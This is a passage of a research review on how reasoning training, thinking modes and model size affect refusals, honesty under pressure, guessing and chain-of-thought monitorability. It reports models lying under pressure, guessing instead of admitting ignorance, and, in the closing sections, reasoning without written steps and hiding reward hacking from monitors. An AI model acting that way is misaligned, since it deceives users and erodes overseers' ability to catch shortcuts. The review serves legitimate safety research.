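| None | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| RL on mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL on code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL on instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL on a mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL on general tasks | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The five trained models share a size and a starting point, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench differ by up to 45 points. The choice of what to reward evidently matters far more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. Only the mathematics and code runs count as reasoning RL, and they had the smallest effects of the five. Training on mathematics lowered the unsafe rate by about 4 points on one benchmark and raised it by about 4 on the other. Training on code lowered it on both, by 13 and 3 points.

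The base model received the requests as plain text to continue, while the trained models received them in a chat format, so some of each change may come from the format. An unsafe rate also doesn't distinguish a refusal from a useless answer. The paper gives no capability scores for these models, so its figures alone aren't enough to adjust the changes for capability. The adjustment would probably go the other way from the Qwen2.5 example, because among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones resisted undisguised harmful requests less well. A gain in capability would then predict a higher unsafe rate, and a model whose rate stayed level would have done better than expected.

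The institute's finished models can also be compared before and after RL. In the reasoning branch, the final RL stage lowered the unsafe rate from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. In the ordinary instruction-tuned branch, it lowered the rate from 5.3% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench but raised it from 8.9% to 9.8% on AILuminate. The reasoning model ended up less safe than the ordinary one by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and both gaps are larger than chance would readily produce. However, earlier training stages had created gaps of 6.9 and 9.3 points, which RL then narrowed.

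This is the best sign in the Olmo 3 results that people may blame reasoning RL for damage done by supervised training on reasoning examples. It doesn't show that rewarding correct mathematics makes a model refuse more, because the RL stage rewarded several kinds of task.

### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts

Kini and colleagues covered six aspects of trustworthiness and grouped their reasoning models by training method: reinforcement learning, supervised training on worked reasoning, and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's output. The widely quoted fall in their safety score for refusing harmful requests, from 80% to 20%, comes only from distilled models. They did not run that test on the models trained by reinforcement learning.

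For those models, the nearest evidence is a toxicity test in which a model continues an offensive passage and a separate program scores the result. The rise of nearly 14 points given earlier compares different mixtures of sizes, since the baseline includes 7B, 8B and 14B models and the RL group does not. Comparing each RL model with its own counterpart gives a larger average rise of 21.7 points.

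This larger figure still can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because most of the counterparts are not the models that RL training started from. The clearest case is DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers applied reasoning RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled reasoning model that the audit also tested. Comparing these two models isolates the RL stage much better than comparing DeepScaleR with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

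| Measure (lower is better) | Instruction-tuned model | Distilled model | Distilled model after reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 10.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Stereotyping, hostile instructions | 6.0% | 25.0% | 22.8% |

Nearly all of the difference from the instruction-tuned model was already present before reasoning RL. The RL stage changed toxicity by less than a point, and it raised stereotyping in one condition and lowered it in the other. This comparison covers only one pair of small models, but most of the damage in the Olmo 3 results also came before the RL stage.

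In the audit, average accuracy on the short moral questions in ETHICS fell from 59.1% to 25.7% after supervised reasoning training, although mathematics scores improved across the study. ETHICS scores correlate closely with general capability across chat models, so a model that gains capability should normally do better on them. A fall this large looks like strong evidence of a separate harm.

But the models had mostly stopped answering these harmless questions, with refusals rising from 0.5% to 82.7%. The 1.5B model refused every question, so it has no accuracy score, and the 25.7% is the average accuracy of the 7B and 14B models on the roughly one quarter of questions they answered. The training clearly damaged the models' ability or willingness to give the required one-phrase verdict, but the result provides little evidence about their moral knowledge.

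The results for reinforcement learning depend just as much on the form of the question. Average accuracy after RL was 53.3%, close to the 59.1% baseline, but individual pairs of models differed. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.0% for DeepScaleR and fell from 82.2% to 37.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When Kini and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, the Qwen comparison reversed, with the instruction-tuned model scoring 57.5% and the reasoning model 87.7%. Because five examples can change the difference from about −45 to +30 percentage points, a capability adjustment of a few points cannot settle the result.

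### Why worked solutions might weaken refusals

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, ran a more controlled test of supervised training. They trained eight models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and scored their responses to harmful requests on a five-point scale, counting 3 or more as harmful. The unsafe rate rose by 5.0 percentage points on average. They then trained models on the same problem texts with the reasoning removed, so the models only had to copy information from the question. The unsafe rate barely changed, so exposure to mathematical text doesn't explain the rise.

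The style of the worked solutions made a much larger difference. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite a set of longer solutions in two versions, one with lazy habits of reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and one without them. Training on the lazy version raised the unsafe rate by about 15 points on average, compared with about 2 points for the other version. That smaller increase comes entirely from Mixtral-8x7B, whose rate rose by 29 points. Across the other seven models, the rate fell by about 2 points on average.

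Both versions teach the same arithmetic, so capability can't easily explain the gap between them. The finding may also apply to reasoning RL, since rewarding the final answer lets a model develop any reasoning habits that produce correct answers. But Yan and colleagues' experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it did not test this.

### Thinking switched on and off

Some models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, which developers call thinking. Turning thinking on changes how a model uses its training but doesn't change its weights. Comparing the two modes therefore holds size and training constant, so it can't show what the reasoning training did.

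*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares thinking off with thinking on in four sizes of Qwen3. Each entry gives the unsafe rate with thinking off, then on. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged responses to both benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 2 judged only the AILuminate responses, and SORRY-Bench's own judge scored only the SORRY-Bench responses.

| Size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 2 | SORRY-Bench's judge |
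|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% → 52.8% | 20.1% → 33.3% | 68.8% → 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% → 40.8% | 9.3% → 21.8% | 50.6% → 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% → 18.9% | 4.3% → 10.1% | 31.3% → 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% → 20.0% | 3.6% → 9.1% | 37.1% → 58.6% |

Thinking raised the unsafe rate in all twelve comparisons. Whether the increase appears to fade or persist in larger models depends on the judge and the requests. At 8B, it shrinks to 1.7 points by Haiku's labels, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0535), but is still more than 21 points by the labels of SORRY-Bench's judge.

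These figures cover only final answers. Harmful details can also appear in the written reasoning before a model refuses, and users of open models can read that reasoning. When a response is counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer gives real help, the four increases were between 5 and 13 points, all far larger than chance would explain.

Yan and colleagues used different requests and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and also found that thinking raised the unsafe rate in larger Qwen3 models. The rate rose from 15.4% to 22.9% at 4B, from 9.8% to 15.7% at 8B, and from 7.6% to 23.1% at 32B. Accuracy on difficult mathematics also rose sharply at all three sizes. In a fourth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking left accuracy almost unchanged (41.7% and 42.1%) but nearly doubled the unsafe rate, from 7.4% to 14.1%. Better performance on mathematics therefore can't explain why that model's answers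 became less safe.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result in *SafeRBench*. They gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful queries, balanced over six topics and three levels of severity, and had GPT-4o rate each answer for risk and for how easily someone could act on it. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier, as in the other studies, but it lowered the risk and raised the refusal rate in mid-sized models. In the largest model (235B), it raised the risk again.

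The choice of judge alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since three quite different judges agreed on the direction in the other Qwen3 study, although GPT-4o was not among them. The requests differ more. The least severe third of the SafeRBench queries concern individuals and contain no actionable detail, and a model that thinks first may turn such a query into harmless advice. The scoring also differs, and an average 0-to-3 risk rating can fall while the number of clearly harmful answers rises. Someone would need to run one study's requests through the other's judge to find out what explains the conflict. For now, the evidence that thinking makes mid-sized Qwen3 models less safe is stronger, because it comes from two research groups and several judges, but the question isn't settled.

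In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four models with and without thinking on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each mode and took the majority outcome, which was the same in both modes for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where thinking changed the outcome, no model improved on both kinds of request. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often.

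If thinking raises a model's unsafe rate but also stops the model from refusing harmless requests, thinking has moved the point at which the model refuses. The model may be no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would show only the loss of safety, which still matters to someone worried about misuse.

Ri and colleagues also found that reasoning rarely determines whether a model refuses. A simple classifier could predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations seldom changed the outcome. If refusals depend mostly on what a model has computed before it starts to reason, longer or better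 reasoning is an unreliable way to improve them, and training that targets refusals directly looks more promising.

### Size alone

Within a family, larger models often help less with plainly worded harmful requests. With thinking off, Qwen3's unsafe rate fell from 47.1% at 0.6B to 16.4% at 4B and was 18.3% at 8B. In tests by Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Instruct's rate fell from 14.5% at 7B to 9.8% at 32B.

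The trend has exceptions at both ends of the size range. On AILuminate, the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model had an unsafe rate of 10.8% and the 3B model 15.5%, possibly because the smaller model more often fails to produce anything useful. In Gao and colleagues' tests with thinking on, the risk rating of Qwen3's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 65.4 at 0.6B to 4.3 at 32B but was 20.7 at 235B. They attribute the reversal to the largest model's tendency to treat harmful queries as legitimate research. One model is weak evidence that risk starts to rise again above a certain size, especially since the 235B model also differs from the 32B model in architecture.

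When Kini and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models under neutral instructions, toxicity was 11.9% at 1.5B, 32.6% at 7B and 27.4% at 14B. A baseline trend for toxicity would therefore slope the opposite way from one for refusals, even within the same model family.

Size offers little protection once someone rewords a request. The Qwen3 models also received the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 alternative styles that kept the original intent. Under the style that worked best against each model, models at every size from 0.6B to 8B fulfilled between 93% and 95% of requests without thinking and between 98% and 99% with it. Taking the worst of 20 styles overstates the danger from an ordinary user, but it fairly measures what a persistent one could achieve. Rewording also affects the capability control. On plainly worded requests, safety rises with size, and a gain in capability predicts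 a gain in safety. Under the most effective rewording, the baseline is almost flat across sizes, so the control would subtract almost nothing.

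## Do honesty, admitting ignorance and readable reasoning improve with capability?

A refusal benchmark gives each model a single score, and researchers have to remove the part due to capability afterwards. Some tests control for much of capability's effect by design. They measure the same model twice on the same item, first to establish what it knows or can do and then to record how it behaves.

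### Honesty under pressure

A model can raise its TruthfulQA score just by knowing more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of honesty that gives no credit for knowing the right answer. Several of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

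1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief on that point.
3. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

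"Belief" here means only a stable answer given without pressure. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. For example, a model that puts the poverty rate above 5% when asked neutrally and below 5% in the press statement is accurate but has lied, while one that puts it below 5% both times is wrong but honest. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples with a lie, so evasive replies and missing beliefs don't lower it.

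The automatic labels are reasonably reliable. They agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the rank correlation with training compute was +87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. By the usual approximation, the interval for the honesty correlation is about −80% to −28%. Models trained with more compute therefore tended to be more accurate and to lie more often, although the strength of the honesty trend depends on how one treats examples with neither a lie nor an honest answer. The published results include every size of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which illustrate the problem. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

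| Size | Accuracy | Lied | Honest | Neither | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 51% |
| 1.5B | 28.8% | 26.9% | 25.7% | 47.4% | 49% |
| 3B | 46.8% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 48% |
| 7B | 51.6% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 43% |
| 14B | 64.4% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 36% |
| 32B | 63.7% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 40% |
| 72B | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 32% |

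The 0.5B model has the best honesty score on the ladder, 84.6%, but gave the fewest honest answers. In more than two-thirds of the examples, it evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. This is a milder form of the flaw in AgentHarm, where a model can look safe because it is incompetent. With such examples excluded, the share of honest answers still falls by 19 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 34 points for the honesty score.

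Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by dropping the examples in which a model had no belief, which weakened the negative correlation with compute. When they also applied a stricter rule, counting a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts at the same prompt, no correlation remained. The safest conclusion is that capability does not make models more honest under pressure, though whether it makes them less honest depends on the scoring.

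The pressure prompts may also measure something other than dishonesty. One of the six kinds asks outright for disinformation, which is close to testing whether the model refuses harmful requests. Others give the model a role in which lying is convenient, and a more capable model may simply be better at playing the role. The disinformation requests alone can't explain the pattern, since it held across all six kinds of prompt, but the test can't distinguish dishonesty from a tendency to do what the situation calls for.

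Honesty can change without a change in capability. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2's honesty score by 12.2 points at 7B and 8.8 points at 13B, with no change to the weights.

The results for reasoning models are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9% of examples, against 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model with the same base. R1 was also more accurate and gave more honest answers, so this looks like a real difference. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, lied in only 25.2%, against 43.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But it also gave fewer honest answers (20.3% against 28.7%), and 54.5% of its examples were classed as "neither". Most of its apparent gain in honesty came from examples that no longer produced a clear answer or belief. Both pairs also differ in training other than reinforcement learning (RL), so neither comparison isolates the effect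 of reasoning RL on honesty.

### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Reasoning RL has a much clearer effect on whether a model admits that it can't answer. In the usual scheme, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, then trying earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing. Trying is therefore the better policy whenever p is above zero, as in an exam that takes off no marks for wrong answers. Subtracting a penalty c for a wrong answer would change this. The average reward for trying becomes p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

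p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, guessing pays only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3 only above 75%.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of the usual scheme. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make unsolvable versions of problems from a set of about 40,000 competition problems, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. If the list starts at 1, the answer is 7. Without that condition, a list from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fits. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

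The researchers trained four models by reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After training on only solvable problems, every model refused unanswerable questions less often, with refusal rates falling by more than 80% in the worst cases.

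A second version of the training replaced 10% of the data with unanswerable problems, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer, first after the usual training and then after the mixed training. SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are.

| Model | Altered competition problems | Unanswerable word problems | SelfAware |
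|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |

This design separates the property from capability better than any regression on five model sizes could. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% on MATH-500 after either kind of training, and its instruction-tuned version scored 72%. Capability therefore can't explain why two models with the same starting weights, training algorithm and mathematical ability differed by 72 points (88 for the instruction-tuned version) in how often they admitted that a problem had no answer.

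The cost in accuracy was small on most tests but less certain on the hardest. Suppose a model puts the probability that a problem is unanswerable at u, and would solve it with probability p if it were answerable. Trying earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u, so declining pays when

u > p / (1 + p)

The model should decline an easy problem (p = 0.9) only if its suspicion u exceeds 0.47, but a hard one (p = 0.1) if u exceeds just 0.09. The mixed reward should therefore lead models to decline some hard problems they might have solved. Scores on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, did fall by 3 to 10 points. But the largest fall was in the 1.5B model, which almost never declined math problems, so at least that fall probably has another cause.

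The 1.5B model is the exception throughout. It may not have been able to tell when a condition was missing, which would mean that admitting ignorance requires some minimum capability. It is also the only mathematics specialist of the four, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of its earlier training.

The very high SelfAware figures need some caution too. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would score close to 100% on SelfAware, and the study's five tests with answerable questions would not reveal this because they are all in mathematics.

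Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far for attributing a particular loss to reasoning RL. Shi and colleagues compared the same models before and after one training procedure, which rules out size and pretraining as causes. They then removed most of the loss in three of the models by changing a tenth of the data. The cause is a reward that gives no credit for abstaining, not reinforcement learning itself, since the same algorithm taught models to abstain when the reward gave credit for it.

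### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience and reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The company calls this the hallucination rate. Correct answers don't enter the formula, so knowing more facts doesn't lower the rate directly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The figures accompanying Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, are 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

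A spread from 4% to 59% among leading models is hard to attribute to capability. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the company's general index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, yet Opus guessed between four and five times as often. The index is an imperfect control for capability, though, because AA-Omniscience is one of its nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high index score to its lower rate of hallucination. Controlling for the index would therefore remove some of the difference in guessing, and a capability score that includes TruthfulQA has the same problem. Factual accuracy alone is a cleaner comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on it among all the models tested but has the highest guessing rate of these five.

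Similarly, among older and smaller models, those that answered correctly more often were not reliably better at acknowledging what they couldn't answer. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) report this in *From Values to Benchmarks*, for which they tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. The city's advisers had said that they could accept a model failing to answer as long as it was honest about its limits.

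The spread also limits how much guessing can be blamed on reasoning RL. All major general-purpose models now go through such training, so if it always produced guessing, no model would have a rate as low as 4%. The most likely explanation is that developers differ in how they reward abstaining, as the experiment on unanswerable problems would predict. But this remains an inference, because nobody has published matched versions of these five models, and they come from only three companies.

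Accuracy still matters to users, because the share of all questions answered wrongly is (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate. For example, a hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and a 59% guessing rate gives about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with 50% accuracy and a 4% guessing rate gives 2. The guessing rate alone can mislead, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. It is also calculated on different questions for each model. The questions that a highly accurate model misses may be those where a wrong answer looks most plausible, so the test removes the direct influence of capability but perhaps not all of it.

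### Reasoning that people can read

Developers and outside testers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to catch plans or shortcuts that don't appear in the answer. This works only as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down. Researchers can test this by giving the model problems to solve without written working, which measures its unwritten reasoning ability, or how much it could do without leaving anything to read. They can also tell the model to leave certain content out of its reasoning, which measures its control over what a reader would see.

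*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used both measures as stand-ins for monitorability. It found that unwritten reasoning improves with better pretraining and with some changes to model architecture. It measured pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that gathers evidence on the same point, reports that unwritten reasoning ability tends to be higher in finished models whose base models had lower perplexity.

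A plausible reason is that a network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a better-trained network can fit more steps of a problem into one pass. The remaining steps have to be written out. Some new architectures, called looped models, run the same layers several times before producing each token, so they can do more steps without writing them out.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are doing so faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing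 out its reasoning, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The ability to reason without writing the steps down is a capability, and it weakens oversight. Readable reasoning therefore conflicts with one kind of capability almost by definition, so a regression on capability is a poor guide here. Subtracting the change predicted by capability would remove much of the loss of readability from the result, so someone who has to supervise the model needs the raw change.

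Monitorability can nevertheless differ between models of equal capability. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, though it used more computation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two looped models, each at different numbers of loops. Across 32 combinations of model, task and stress test, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in task performance or reasoning length, but 32 cases may be too few to detect a moderate correlation.

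The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled than that of pretraining. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that scaling up reinforcement learning could make written reasoning drift away from readable language, and that rewarding only the final output still puts some pressure on the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025. Xiong and colleagues followed two small models through training and found that monitorability rose on some subjects and fell on others.

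OpenAI's two studies of models' control over their written reasoning seem to disagree. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control increases somewhat with model size but falls quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. The two findings may both be right, since post-training covers many methods and the earlier result came from two families of open models. Developers' choices also seem to matter. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's models, even weaker ones, tend to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's.

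The best-isolated cause is a training mistake in which the reward process can see the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run with this flaw. References to reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the difference.

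Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models without that problem. Ordinary reasoning RL rewards correct answers and neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning itself. No study has yet isolated a consistent effect of ordinary reasoning RL on readability in models as capable as today's best.
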